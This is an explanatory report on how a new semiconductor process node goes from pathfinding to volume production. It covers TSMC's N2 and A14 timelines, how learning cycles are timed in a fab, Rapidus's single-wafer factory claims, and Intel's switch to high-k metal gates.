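# The critical path of a new semiconductor process node, from pathfinding to volume production

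## What a process node is and how its development is staged

A semiconductor process node is a named generation of chip manufacturing technology. It consists of a type of transistor, a system of wiring, the rules that chip designers must follow, and a process flow, which is the ordered list of steps that turns a blank silicon wafer into working circuits. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes chips to other companies' designs, has recently started a new leading-edge node about every three years. But C.C. Wei, its chief executive, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it takes five to seven years to develop a node, build the capacity and ramp up output.

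### How a chip is built

Factories build chips in layers on a wafer, a flat disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. To make one layer of wiring, a machine deposits a thin film of insulator over the whole wafer, and another coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. A scanner projects the image of a mask onto the resist, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest patterns, and a developer liquid washes away part of the resist to leave the pattern. Plasma then etches trenches where the insulator is bare. The factory strips the resist, cleans the wafer, fills the trenches with metal, polishes the surface flat and starts the next layer on top.

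The factory builds the transistors first, then the contacts that reach down to them, then a stack of wiring layers. A leading-edge flow repeats the patterning cycle dozens of times, in hundreds of separate steps, and a wafer spends months in the factory. Each pattern has to line up with the one beneath it to within a few nanometres. A fault in an early step may stay hidden until someone tests a finished circuit, which is much of the reason node programmes take so long.

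Node names once referred to a physical length, but no critical dimension of a "2-nanometre" chip now has to measure two nanometres. Chip designers care about the process design kit (PDK), the package of rules, device models and files for designing chips on a node. A layout drawn for one node will not normally work on another, so foundries try to keep later variants compatible. TSMC's A13, for example, is a 97% optical shrink of its A14 node with backward-compatible design rules, so designs can move from A14 to A13. TSMC plans A13 for one year after A14, but this short interval does not indicate how long a full node takes, because a variant inherits most of its parent's process.

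The company that owns the flow is either a foundry, such as TSMC, or a manufacturer that also designs its own chips, such as Intel. Toolmakers supply the scanners, deposition chambers and etchers, and materials suppliers provide the resists, gases and mask blanks. Both often develop new versions of their products alongside the node. Research institutes work further ahead. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC listed imec in Belgium and the Semiconductor Research Corporation in the United States as long-standing partners. Chip designers, the foundry's customers, join well before the process is ready. TSMC now engages with them at least two to three years in advance, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

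### The stages and their gates

The stages below follow common industry usage. Companies name and divide them differently, and rarely publish the criteria a node must meet to move from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Input | Output | Gate that ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinding | Targets for speed, power, density and cost; candidate materials, transistor designs and patterning schemes | One chosen transistor and wiring scheme, with draft design rules | Management commits staff and money to that choice |
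| Module development | The chosen scheme | A working recipe for each module, the group of steps that builds one feature such as the gate or the contacts | Each module meets its targets for dimensions, electrical behaviour and defects |
| Integration | Module recipes; masks for a test vehicle, a chip made only to measure the process | A baseline: one complete flow that yields working memory and logic circuits | Yield and transistor performance reach target, and engineers freeze the flow |
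| Reliability qualification | Wafers from the frozen flow | Stress-test evidence that circuits will last | The required tests pass |
| Customer product qualification | A finished customer design, the PDK and early production wafers | Packaged and tested customer chips | The customer approves the product for sale |
| Ramp | A qualified process and product; a factory with its tools installed | Saleable chips in growing numbers | Output holds at the planned yield and rate |

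Every stage consists of learning cycles, in which engineers change the process, run wafers, measure them and decide what to change next.

TSMC has disclosed two of its gates, but not the thresholds for passing them. In its annual report for 2019, it wrote that yields of logic and SRAM (a dense memory circuit used as the standard test of a new process) had met expectations on its 5-nanometre node, and that the node had reached risk production, the early production described below. A year later, it planned to complete "technology qualification for risk production" of its 3-nanometre node in 2021.

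In practice the stages overlap. TSMC's *Operational Highlights* records that during 2023 engineers were evaluating the reliability of the 2-nanometre node while still setting up its baseline and raising its yield, and that major customers had begun to test their own circuit blocks in silicon. The first customer tape-out, the release of a complete design for mask making, came in 2024, and reliability qualification was still listed as work for 2025. The foundry will not promise normal yield, or the customer will not order in quantity, until the node has passed the relevant gate, but work on the next stage has usually begun long before. The overlap saves time but can lead to rework, since a change to the process after tape-out can force a customer to redesign part of a chip and pay for new masks.

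### The critical path

Overlapping work makes it hard to see what sets the end date. Planners answer this by listing the tasks, noting which must wait for which, and adding up the durations along every chain of dependent tasks. The longest chain is the critical path. A small invented programme has five tasks:

| Task | Months | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| A. Develop the transistor module | 12 | nothing |
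| B. Develop the wiring module | 8 | nothing |
| C. Integrate both into one flow | 10 | A and B |
| D. Build the factory and install tools | 18 | nothing |
| E. Qualify the process and start production | 6 | C and D |

Three chains lead to the end of the programme. A-C-E takes 12 + 10 + 6 = 28 months, and B-C-E and D-E take 24 months each. The programme takes as long as its longest chain, which is 28 months.

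If the wiring team halved its work from 8 months to 4, it would finish early and wait for the transistor team, and the programme would still take 28 months. Halving the construction time would remove nine months of building work and also leave the end date unchanged. Halving task A would remove six months of work but shorten the programme by only four, because at 24 months the other two chains become the longest. Task E lies on every chain, so each month cut from it shortens the programme by a month.

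Speeding up a task, whether with AI or a second etcher, shortens the programme only if the task is on the critical path, and only until another chain of tasks becomes the longest. The critical path can also change partway through because task durations are uncertain. For example, a late tool delivery can make factory readiness the limiting factor halfway through a programme previously limited by yield.

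Wei's figure of five to seven years is the elapsed time for technology, capacity and ramp together. It does not show how long each takes or which one determines the overall time. He added that "there are no shortcuts", which may well be right, but the market leader would also want customers and potential competitors to believe it.

### N2 from first disclosure to volume production

N2 is TSMC's 2-nanometre node and its first with nanosheet transistors, in which the gate wraps around a stack of thin horizontal sheets of silicon. Its public history begins on 18 September 2019, when the chairman, Mark Liu, said that the company had set up a 2-nanometre pathfinding group, according to SemiMedia's *TSMC announces the launch of 2nm process development* (2019). The company then expected development to take four years and production to begin by 2024. In its report for 2019, TSMC also dated the launch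 of 2-nanometre research and development to that year. According to a timeline posted on the forum SemiWiki, the company began its construction plan for Fab 20, in Hsinchu, in November 2019, and for a second site, Fab 22, in June 2022.

The end of pathfinding is less clear. TSMC wrote in its annual report for 2020 that, "following initial research and pathfinding", it had moved 2 nanometres into the development stage that year, with work on test vehicles, masks and pilot runs in silicon. TSMC's *2021 Business Overview* lists the same activities but puts the start of development in 2021. The stage may have spanned both years, or TSMC may have reused a sentence from the earlier report. Either way, an outsider cannot date the boundary more precisely than to within a year.

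TSMC's annual reports place baseline setup and yield learning in 2022, and yield enhancement and the first customer silicon in 2023. By the end of 2024, TSMC reported, customers had qualified circuit blocks and the first of them had taped out, while the lithography team worked on yield for risk production. In January 2025, TechNode's *TSMC completes risk production of 2nm process with 5000 wafers* (2025) cited a Taiwanese newspaper's report of a limited risk run of about 5,000 wafers in Hsinchu. TSMC did not announce that figure. It still listed support for 2-nanometre risk production among its lithography work for 2025, so that run may not have been the last.

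Volume production of TSMC's N2 began in the fourth quarter of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* cited a line on the company's website and suggested that Kaohsiung had started first, with Hsinchu to follow. TSMC, the better source, said on its January call that N2 had entered high-volume manufacturing at both sites during that quarter.

TSMC has not published when it chose N2's final transistor design, froze the design rules or passed reliability qualification, so any bar chart of the node's stages relies on inference. A reasonable estimate is that pathfinding ran from 2019 or earlier until 2020 or 2021, module development and early integration from then into 2022, and the main integration effort from 2022 to 2025. On this estimate, reliability work and customer work both overlap the main integration effort from 2023 onwards.

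How long N2 took therefore depends on the starting point. It took a little over six years counting from Liu's disclosure, and one or two years less counting from the development stage. A much older convention gives a far smaller number. In *From the Front Lines*, the industry analyst Hutcheson (2013) measured the "R&D quarters" before a node's production ramp from the start of the previous node's ramp. By that measure, TSMC's 28-nanometre node took longer than the 65- and 40-nanometre nodes and as long as the troubled 90-nanometre one, although the climb to volume, once it had begun, was getting faster. For N2, the count would start in 2022, when TSMC's 3-nanometre node entered volume production, as the company told shareholders. That gives about three years, half the real span, because N2's development had already been running for years by then. Hutcheson's figures are useful as a history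 of the spacing between nodes, and Hutcheson likewise inferred from them that companies were having to start earlier.

### What "production" can mean

Liu's 2019 forecast of production by 2024 may have referred to risk production or volume production, as SemiMedia did not specify which. By the time of its report on 2022, TSMC had scheduled N2 risk production for 2024 and volume production for 2025, so the forecast may not have been off by a year.

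In risk production, the foundry runs customers' wafers before it will guarantee normal yield. The customer accepts that some wafers may carry few good chips in exchange for early chips to test and perhaps sell. Volume production is sustained output of saleable chips at planned yield and rate, but companies announce it when it begins, and output may still be small then. TSMC has tended to start the two stages in successive calendar years. It started risk production of N3E, a variant of its 3-nanometre node, in 2022 and volume production in the fourth quarter of 2023. N2's schedule had the same spacing. When dates are given only by year, a one-year gap can mean anything from a few weeks to almost two years.

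What "mass production" means also depends on the kind of factory. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* counts Intel's 18A node as having entered mass production in November 2025, though on development lines in Oregon, whereas TSMC began making N2 in two factories built for volume production.

Revenue comes later still. TSMC reported no 2-nanometre share in its breakdown of wafer revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025, when volume production began. By the second quarter of 2026 the share was 3%. TSMC's inventory also grew that quarter by seven days of sales, to 87, mainly because of the N2 ramp, as one would expect while a factory fills with wafers that customers haven't yet paid for. The share reached 8% in the third quarter, according to the transcript in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's October call. For a planner who needs chips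 in quantity, the fourth quarter of 2025 would have been much too early a supply date.

### The announced dates for A14

A14 is the next full node after N2 and uses a second generation of nanosheets. TSMC dates the start of its development to 2023, two years before N2 reached volume production. TSMC (2025) publicly announced A14 on 23 April 2025, with production planned for 2028. In July 2026 the company said that risk production would start in 2027 and volume production in 2028, and that customers were already taping out designs, ahead of schedule. In the most recent statement, on the October call, Wei confirmed both years, as 张 reported, and said that the company had begun to prepare A14 capacity.

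| Milestone | N2 | A14 |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC reports start of development | 2019 (launch); 2020 or 2021 (development stage) | 2023 |
| Baseline setup first listed in an annual report | 2022 | 2024 |
| Customer tape-outs | First in 2024 | Under way by July 2026 |
| Risk production | Scheduled for 2024 | Planned for 2027 |
| Volume production | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Planned for 2028 |

A14 is planned to reach volume production five years after the reported start of its development in 2023, which is the lower end of Wei's range. This doesn't show that A14 is a faster node than N2, because the 2023 date leaves out whatever pathfinding came before it, and the company may not have meant the same thing by "started development" on the two occasions. The baseline row allows a slightly better comparison. N2 took about three years to go from baseline setup to volume production, and A14 is due to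 take about four. Annual reports are too coarse to support a firm conclusion, but they show no sign that the later node is moving faster.

TSMC has committed only to 2028 for volume production of A14. In *預估台積電A14於1H28量產 同年產能為英特爾14A 7.5倍以上* (2026), dated 28 October, DIGITIMES uses the progress of factory fitting-out and supply-chain information to forecast a start in the first half of that year, with Apple likely to be among the first customers.

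## How to measure one learning cycle

Yearly milestones like those for N2 and A14 are too coarse to show where the time goes, so a planner has to time individual learning cycles. Most of the data already exists, because a factory's control software logs when each lot enters and leaves a machine. The human steps are harder to date, because the day an engineer settled on an explanation or a manager approved the next experiment may appear only in an email.

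### Six components and their timestamps

A cycle runs from the start of one experiment to the start of the next experiment that depends on its result.

| Component | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Mask making | Engineers release the mask data to the mask shop | The mask that the lot needs next reaches the factory, ready for use |
| Queueing | The lot is ready for a process step | A machine takes the lot in |
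| Raw process time | A machine takes the lot in | The machine releases the lot |
| In-line measurement | The lot is ready for an inspection | The inspection tool releases the lot |
| Analysis latency | The lot finishes its last process step | Engineers record an explanation of the results |
| Decision latency | Engineers record the explanation | The next experiment begins, with a mask order or a lot start |

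Queueing, processing and in-line measurement recur throughout the flow, so the planner adds up each one across all the steps. Around 2017, an advanced logic process already had 600 to 1,000 steps or more, according to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. Every hour has to go into exactly one row, or the total will not match the elapsed time.

Some hours could go into more than one row. A lot can start before the masks for its upper layers exist, so mask making should include only the time when the lot is idle waiting for a mask. Electrical tests on finished wafers count as analysis latency, while inspections partway through the flow, and the wait for the inspection tool, count as in-line measurement. That wait may be longer than the inspection. *Fab Trade-Offs*, an article by Robinson from the factory-software supplier INFICON, relays a report from one factory where automated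 optical inspection was quick but the queues for it were long.

Raw process time also includes some waiting. Robert Leachman, who studies factory operations at the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that a wafer may spend one minute under the scanner while its lot occupies the machine for 45 minutes, because no wafer leaves until the whole lot has gone through. The log shows all 45 minutes as processing.

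Holds are the easiest to misclassify. An engineer often asks the factory to stop a lot at a certain step for a check, and the lot then waits for that engineer. This wait belongs under decision latency, even though it looks like queueing, because a faster machine would not shorten it. Robinson estimates that process engineers are on site for about 25% of the hours that a factory runs, which is 42 hours of a 168-hour week. If the engineer works those hours in five equal shifts from Monday to Friday, a hold that falls due at a random moment waits about 15 hours on average just for the engineer to arrive. Ten such holds would add six days to a lot's cycle time. Naming a second engineer on another shift would remove much of that delay at almost no cost.

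### Little's law and why queues grow

In steady operation, cycle time equals work in progress divided by output rate (Little's law). In an example that the inspection-equipment maker KLA-Tencor gave to Semiconductor Engineering, a factory that holds 12,000 lots and starts 4,000 a month has a cycle time of three months. Dividing by starts gives the same answer as dividing by output only when the two rates match, which they don't during a ramp. If the same factory started 4,000 lots a month but finished only 3,000, dividing by starts would still give three months, while dividing by output would give four, reflecting the growing backlog.

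A factory with a fixed output can therefore shorten its cycle time only by holding fewer lots at once. Little's law does not determine how few lots the factory can hold, because that depends on how busy the machines are.

Suppose a machine is busy 90% of the time and breaks down for an hour. During that hour, 0.9 hours of new work arrives. When the machine restarts, new work still takes up 90% of its time, leaving 10% for the backlog, so catching up takes nine hours. At 50% use it would take one hour, and at 95% it would take nineteen. In general, a machine with utilisation *u* needs *u*/(1 − *u*) hours to recover from each hour lost.

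The same factor appears in the simplest model of a queue, with one machine, random arrivals and equally random processing times:

average wait = processing time × *u*/(1 − *u*)

Including processing, a lot spends twice its processing time at a machine that is busy 50% of the time, ten times at 90% and twenty times at 95%. Real multiples are lower because lots arrive more evenly than the model assumes and can usually go to any of several machines. In *Durations of process steps?*, a forum thread started by jms_embedded, one poster put average cycle time at 2.5 to 3.5 times raw process time. The steep rise near full use comes from random variation when there is little spare capacity. The poster attributed it to Little's law, but that law holds at any level of use. Another poster thought that a factory with good scheduling software and no machines down should easily get below 2.5. These estimates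 are informal, but they fit what Michael Lercel of the scanner maker ASML told Semiconductor Engineering, which is that a factory can run at raw process time when utilisation is very low, and queues lengthen as it fills.

The average time at a step is also about twice as long when a factory approves only one machine for it instead of two, according to Robinson. In the simple model, with two machines sharing one queue, the time at the step falls from 1/(1 − *u*) to 1/(1 − *u*²) times the processing time, a ratio of 1 + *u*, or 1.9 at 90% use. New processes are especially exposed to this delay because factories sometimes accept a single approved machine for a new low-volume flow and plan to add another later.

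Volume factories keep their machines busy because idle machines are expensive. A development line can instead keep spare capacity so that experimental lots rarely wait. This speeds up learning, but it means paying for machines that stand idle for part of the day.

### Days per mask layer

Flows differ in length, so factories compare their speed in days per mask layer, which is cycle time divided by the number of lithography mask layers. Around 2017, Leachman told Semiconductor Engineering that an average factory took 1 to 1.5 days per layer and that the best had got down to 0.8. The same article gave layer counts and approximate cycle times for successive nodes:

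| Node | Mask layers | Approximate cycle time |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40 to 50 | 40 days |
| 14 nm and 10 nm | 60 | 60 days |
| 7 nm (expected) | 80 to 85 | 80 to 85 days |
| 5 nm (possible, without EUV) | 100 | 100 days |

These cycle times assume roughly one day per layer, the fast end of Leachman's usual range. At 1.5 days per layer, an 80-layer flow would take 120 days. A young process also runs more slowly than a mature one, so development lots may take longer than later production lots.

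The counts for 7 and 5 nanometres were forecasts for older lithography, which had to split a dense pattern over several masks. EUV can often print such a pattern with one mask, and Lercel expected it to save at least a month at 7 nanometres, though ASML sells the EUV scanners. Using fewer masks can also make days per layer misleading. If a factory replaced three quick layers with one slower one, its days per layer would rise while its cycle time fell. Some patterning methods lengthen the cycle by adding deposition and etching steps without adding a mask. Days per layer is therefore a fair way to track one flow over time but a poor way to compare flows with different patterning.

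Foundries treat current cycle times as proprietary. In the opening post of the forum thread, jms_embedded wrote that the figure usually given for a good factory is 1.5 to 2 days per layer, which is slower than Leachman's range, but named no factory or node. More recently, in *Up and Running with Rapidus*, Koike (2025), chief executive of the Japanese foundry start-up Rapidus, put the standard turnaround of a conventional factory at 120 days. He did not state a layer count, but 120 days would be 1.5 days per layer for 80 layers or 1.2 days for 100. He was also promoting a faster service from Rapidus.

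### Mask turnaround

An experiment that changes a pattern needs at least one new mask. Mask shops measure turnaround time from receiving the data to shipping the mask. Semiconductor Engineering reported results from a survey of mask shops by the eBeam Initiative, an industry group for electron-beam mask technology. The average turnaround time was 7.28 days for a 28-nanometre mask, 12.82 days at 16 to 20 nanometres and 8.67 days at 14 nanometres, with 9.52 days expected at 10 and 7 nanometres.

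Later surveys suggest that the expectation was too low. Semiconductor Digest's *eBeam Initiative surveys report increased optimism for EUV and new photomask trends* (2017) gives an average of nearly 12 days for the more critical layers at 7 to 10 nanometres, and Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results* (2019) gives 11 days for masks from 7 up to 11 nanometres. EUV masks probably take longer. In a 2022 survey of industry specialists (Semiconductor Digest, 2022), 70% predicted that EUV masks in 2024 would take longer to turn around than the most advanced conventional masks did in 2022.

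Drawing the pattern takes up little of the time needed to make a mask. Mask makers using multi-beam writers, which draw with many electron beams at once, reported an average write time of 12.14 hours (TMCnet, 2020). The other ten days or so go to preparing the data, processing, inspecting and repairing the mask, and waiting between those steps, so a faster writer would save hours at most.

The yield of EUV masks in the same survey was 91%, so about one in eleven failed. If failures are independent, an experiment that needs ten new EUV masks has a 61% chance that at least one will fail. Remaking a mask is less likely to delay the lot if the mask is for a later layer, because a lot that moves at 1.2 days per layer takes about two months to reach its fiftieth.

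### One full-flow cycle and one short loop

In a hypothetical example, a lot waits 9.5 days for new masks, then spends 96 days in the factory, including in-line measurement, at 1.2 days for each of its 80 layers. Engineers then take 10 days to test the wafers and explain the results, and another 5 days to get the next experiment approved and started.

| Component | Days | Share of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
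| Mask making | 9.5 | 8% |
| Time in the factory | 96 | 80% |
| Analysis latency | 10 | 8% |
| Decision latency | 5 | 4% |
| Whole cycle | 120.5 | 100% |

If analysis and decisions took no time, the cycle would last 105.5 days instead of 120.5, a speed-up of about 1.14, and the team would complete 3.5 cycles a year instead of 3. No AI system that worked only on analysis and decisions could do better in this example. A real one would do worse, because part of the 10 days is physical work, such as probing the wafers. Finding the cause of a failure also often means cutting out the faulty spot and imaging it in an electron microscope.

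Reducing queueing can save more time. If cycle time is three times raw process time, the 96 days consist of 32 days of processing and 64 days of waiting. Halving the waiting would shorten the learning cycle to 88.5 days, a speed-up of 1.36, without any change to the analysis.

The result depends on the assumption that analysis and decisions take 15 days. In an organisation that needed 45 days for them, the cycle would last 150.5 days, and removing those 45 days would make the cycle 1.43 times as fast. This is a good reason to measure the human steps before buying anything to shorten them.

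A short loop, an experiment that runs only part of the flow, takes 29 days if it spends 14 days in the factory and reuses existing masks. Analysis and decisions take the other 15 days, just over half of the cycle, so removing them would speed it up 2.07 times. Halving them would speed it up 1.35 times, about as much as halving all the queues would for a full-flow lot. If the loop needs a new mask, it takes 38.5 days and the maximum speed-up from faster analysis and decisions falls to 1.64. Faster analysis is therefore worth most early in a programme, when engineers can test single steps in isolation, and less once their questions concern the complete flow.

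### Shortening and overlapping cycles

The most direct way to shorten a cycle is to send a lot to the front of every queue. In jms_embedded's thread, a chip designer described paying TSMC $2.5 million to get one lot of 5-nanometre wafers ten days sooner. The poster put this at less than 20% of the cost of the chip's masks, and said that a production line has very few such slots each month. In the worked example, ten days is two thirds of what eliminating all analysis and decision time would save. The fee reflects the delay to other lots and the drop in the line's output. A development team's urgent lots also delay its ordinary ones, and the advantage disappears if the team marks every lot urgent.

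Engineers can also keep partly processed wafers in reserve. If an experiment changes layer 61 of 80, wafers parked after layer 60 have only 20 layers left to run. These take 24 days at the same speed, which shortens the whole cycle from 120.5 days to 48.5. But parked wafers tie up money, and their early layers were made with the recipes in use before they were parked. If the transistor recipe has changed since then, an experiment on the reserve will test the new wiring on an obsolete transistor. The wafers also have to be parked at a point where the exposed surface is stable. Robinson explains that factories set time limits between certain steps, such as a clean and the bake that follows it, and a lot that exceeds the limit has to go back and repeat the earlier step.

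Splitting a lot gets more answers from a cycle without making it longer. Engineers might divide 25 wafers into five groups of five and give each group a different etch time at one step. Because the groups go through all the other steps on the same dates, much of the usual drift between lots cancels out. But each setting is tested on only five wafers, so the random error of its average is about 2.2 times that of a full lot (the square root of five), which can hide a small improvement in yield. Splits also add handling and create more chances to run the wrong recipe.

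With staggered starts, the team launches a new lot every two weeks without waiting for the previous one to finish. The first result arrives after 120.5 days, and another follows every two weeks. By Little's law, the team then has 120.5/14, or between eight and nine, experiments under way at any time. It has to pay for all of those wafers, and a flaw found in the first lot may already be in several later lots. Only lots that have not yet reached the faulty step can benefit from the correction.

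Staggering works when the experiments are independent. Four independent experiments that start two weeks apart all finish within 162.5 days. If each experiment depends on the one before, the team can't specify the next lot until it understands the previous lot's results, so the four take 482 days.

A team can sometimes get around this by preparing a follow-up lot for each possible outcome in advance and discarding those that turn out to be irrelevant. If each experiment has three possible outcomes, a chain of four experiments requires 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 lots instead of four, all started at once. The team must also list the possible outcomes beforehand, so it will not have a follow-up lot ready for an unexpected defect. The duration of the longest dependent chains depends on how long each cycle takes and how many cycles they contain. AI can also help by choosing better experiments, which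 can reduce the number of cycles, but timing a single cycle does not capture this benefit.

### Rapidus's single-wafer factory

Rapidus has built its business around a shorter cycle. Eight Japanese companies founded it in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips with technology licensed from IBM, and the Japanese government has committed more than ¥2.35 trillion to it (Faisal, 2026, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*). Its factory, IIM-1, is in Chitose, Hokkaido.

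In a conventional factory, many machines treat wafers one at a time, but some furnaces for oxidation and film deposition heat a large batch together, with the same settings for every wafer. Wafers may wait for the batch to fill, go through a long run, and then queue at the next machine because they all arrive at once. Rapidus uses single-wafer machines for every step of wafer processing. Its engineers can therefore adjust the process on one wafer, inspect it and, if the change works, apply it to the wafers that follow, according to the company's July 2025 release on SemiWiki.

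Koike claimed the following turnaround times at the Hot Chips conference in August 2025:

| | Standard lot | Top-priority lot |
|---|---|---|
| Batch and single-wafer machines mixed | 120 days | 50 days |
| Single-wafer machines only | 50 days | 15 days |

van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, gave the same account of the claim. Koike's slide labels the figures as in-house research data, so they are not measurements of a working production line. The idea is also much older than the company. An earlier Rapidus presentation, Ishimaru (2024), in *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing*, cites a simulation from a conference paper that Koike wrote in 2000. It compared mixed processing with single-wafer processing in lots of 25 and of 13 wafers, and the largest reduction shown is 60%. Going from 120 days to 50 is a cut of 58%, near the top of what the simulation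 found.

Single-wafer processing could also make production slower, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*, because the machines process fewer wafers per hour at some steps and moving wafers individually adds overhead. The machines also cost more. Lower throughput keeps each machine busier for the same number of wafers, and queues grow steeply as machines approach full use, so the promised 50 days depends on how heavily Rapidus loads the factory. To reduce the waiting between steps, the company also plans to replace the usual overhead rail transport with a grid system and to use AI to manage production.

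One real lot supports part of the claim. According to Koike, Rapidus started its first lot on 16 June 2025 and finished processing it in 12 days and almost 19 hours. The company had the electrical characteristics of working transistors on 10 July. But that lot ran through a new factory with little else in it, where queues would have been short with any kind of machine. Koike did not say how many layers the lot had, and a lot made to test transistors needs far less wiring than a product. The dates do show that about 11 of the 24 days from start to result came after the wafers were finished, much as in the short loop above. Rapidus has since opened an analysis centre next to the factory. TrendForce says the centre handles physical and chemical analysis, electrical characterisation and reliability testing. Its location should at least save the time spent shipping samples.

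If the claimed times hold, analysis and decisions will matter more to Rapidus than to its competitors. A cycle with 50 days in the factory takes 74.5 days if masks, analysis and decisions take as long as before. Removing the 15 days of analysis and decisions would make that cycle 1.25 times as fast. A priority lot that spends 15 days in the factory has a 39.5-day cycle, and removing the same analysis and decision time would make it 1.61 times as fast.

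The evidence from 2026 does not settle whether Rapidus will meet these times. In April, Rapidus (2026) reported that it had met its front-end goals for the fiscal year that ended in March, including a working transistor and an early PDK for selected customers. It planned to implement and validate the equipment, transport and production control for its fast-turnaround system in the year ahead. The economy ministry's schedule, METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026), calls for the fast-turnaround pilot line to be completed and proven on a test chip in fiscal 2027, which starts in April 2027. In June, METI (2026) told a government committee that outside experts had judged progress sufficient for the government to approve another ¥631.5 billion. In July, Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* noted that the company had still not published a yield figure.

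On 11 November, 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026) cited unnamed insiders who said Rapidus could not yet make usable SRAM. They said the company had needed stable SRAM production by the summer to stay on schedule and was at least months behind. Rapidus replied that it still aimed to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 and that its research details were confidential, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). In December, Faisal relayed a Nikkei report that only standard chips would meet that date. The high-performance chips for AI data centres, which would probably bring most of the large orders, had been delayed to fiscal 2028 or later because customers were asking for more and their PDK needed more work.

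A missed SRAM milestone doesn't disprove the claim about cycle time, because a fast line can still face a hard problem and Rapidus has not said how many cycles it has run or how long they took. But even with 74.5-day cycles, it would have had time for only about six full-flow experiments in sequence in the sixteen months between the first transistor results and the November reports, compared with three at the conventional 120 days in the factory.

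## Choosing materials and transistor designs, and how long they take to reach production

Rapidus licensed its 2-nanometre technology from IBM, so it could start with much of the pathfinding done. Before it can run full-flow lots, a company that develops its own node must choose the shape of the transistor, the materials for the gate and its insulator, the metals for the wiring and a way to print the finest patterns. These choices depend on one another. For example, a gate metal with excellent electrical properties is useless if a later step makes it hot enough to react with the insulator.

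AI could save time in pathfinding, because most pathfinding experiments are short loops in which analysis and decisions can take up half the cycle. But past innovations were also delayed for years because no machine could make them or no product needed them, and faster analysis would have done little to shorten those delays.

### From simulation to industrial wafers

Engineers start with the cheapest tests and save the expensive ones for the candidates that survive.

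| Evidence | What engineers do | What eliminates a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Calculate the properties of a material or transistor from physics | It conducts, insulates or switches too poorly even in an ideal structure |
| Blanket films | Coat a whole wafer, without any pattern, and measure the film | The film is rough, impure or uneven, or reacts with the silicon |
| Single devices | Build capacitors, then individual transistors | The device traps charge, leaks, switches at the wrong voltage, carries too little current or fails after heating |
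| Small circuits | Put both types of transistor on one wafer, in simple logic and memory cells | No single flow makes both types well, or the transistors vary too much |
| Industrial wafers | Run full-size wafers through production machines | Too few circuits work, they wear out too soon, or they cost too much to make |

Transistors are either n-type, which conduct with electrons, or p-type, which conduct with holes, the gaps left by missing electrons. Logic circuits pair the two types so that, ideally, current flows only during switching. A material that works in only one type therefore needs a second material for the other.

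Each test includes something the previous one left out. A simulation often assumes a clean, regular structure. A blanket film has real roughness and impurities, but no edges and few neighbouring materials. A single transistor has edges and more neighbouring materials, but an engineer can report the best one on the wafer, whereas a chip needs billions of transistors that all work.

Contamination can also rule out a candidate that performs well. Some metals spread through silicon and spoil transistors, so a factory may keep wafers containing an unfamiliar element out of its shared machines until engineers show that the wafers are safe to process there. Speed is another obstacle. Panaman (2025), in *Bridging the lab-to-fab gap accelerates semiconductor innovation and commercialization*, notes that a laboratory can fine-tune a process by hand over days or weeks, whereas a factory needs results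 in seconds under tight control. Panaman runs a materials-development service for chipmakers and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

### How Intel replaced the gate insulator

Intel's high-k metal gate, which it introduced at its 45-nanometre node in 2007, shows how these tests work in practice. A transistor is a switch whose gate draws charge into a channel through a thin insulating layer. For each unit of area, the charge that the gate draws in per volt is its capacitance:

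capacitance per unit area = ε₀*k*/*t*

Here *t* is the thickness of the insulator, *k* is its dielectric constant and ε₀ is a physical constant. More capacitance gives the gate more control over the current, and for decades chipmakers increased it by thinning the insulator. By Intel's 90-nanometre node, in production from 2003, the insulator was a layer of silicon dioxide 1.2 nanometres thick, or about five atoms. Electrons tunnelled through it, and about 100 times as much current leaked as in chips made two years earlier.

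A material with a higher dielectric constant, *k*, gives the same capacitance with a thicker layer, which electrons cross less easily. One expert estimated in Physics Today's *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors* that the new insulator had a dielectric constant six to eight times that of silicon dioxide. At six times, a 7.2-nanometre layer would have the same capacitance as 1.2 nanometres of silicon dioxide.

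Bohr, Chau and colleagues at Intel wrote *The High-k Solution* (2007) as the first chips went into production. They were reporting their own success, so their account probably makes the work look tidier than it was. The search for a new insulator began in the mid-1990s with at least eight candidates, including oxides of aluminium, titanium, hafnium and zirconium. To get results quickly, the team built simple capacitors instead of transistors and repeatedly charged and discharged them.

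For two years every candidate performed poorly. Charge got trapped at the boundary between the insulator and the gate electrode, so the voltage needed to store a given charge drifted from one cycle to the next. The team had made the films by sputtering and a form of chemical vapour deposition, and both methods left tiny gaps and pockets that trapped the charge.

The team then tried atomic layer deposition, in which a gas reacts with the surface until it has formed one layer of atoms, and the reaction stops. A second gas adds the next layer, and so on. Hafnium- and zirconium-based films grown this way were far more stable. At least two sound materials had therefore done badly in the early capacitor tests because the films were poor, and a programme that dropped every candidate after the first failures would have lost them.

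#### Threshold voltage and mobility

The first transistors with the new insulators had too high a threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor turns on. Their mobility, a measure of how easily charge moves through the channel, was too low. Other companies had the same problems.

Experiments and physical models traced both faults to the combination of the new insulator with the usual silicon gate. The atoms of a high-*k* material shift readily in an electric field, which gives the material its high *k*. Their vibrations also pass into the channel and deflect electrons. Simulations by Intel and others indicated that a gate with many more free electrons would screen out the vibrations. Metal can hold hundreds of times as many free electrons as silicon, and experiments confirmed that metal gates restored the mobility. Metal also bonded better with the insulator, which removed one cause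 of the high threshold.

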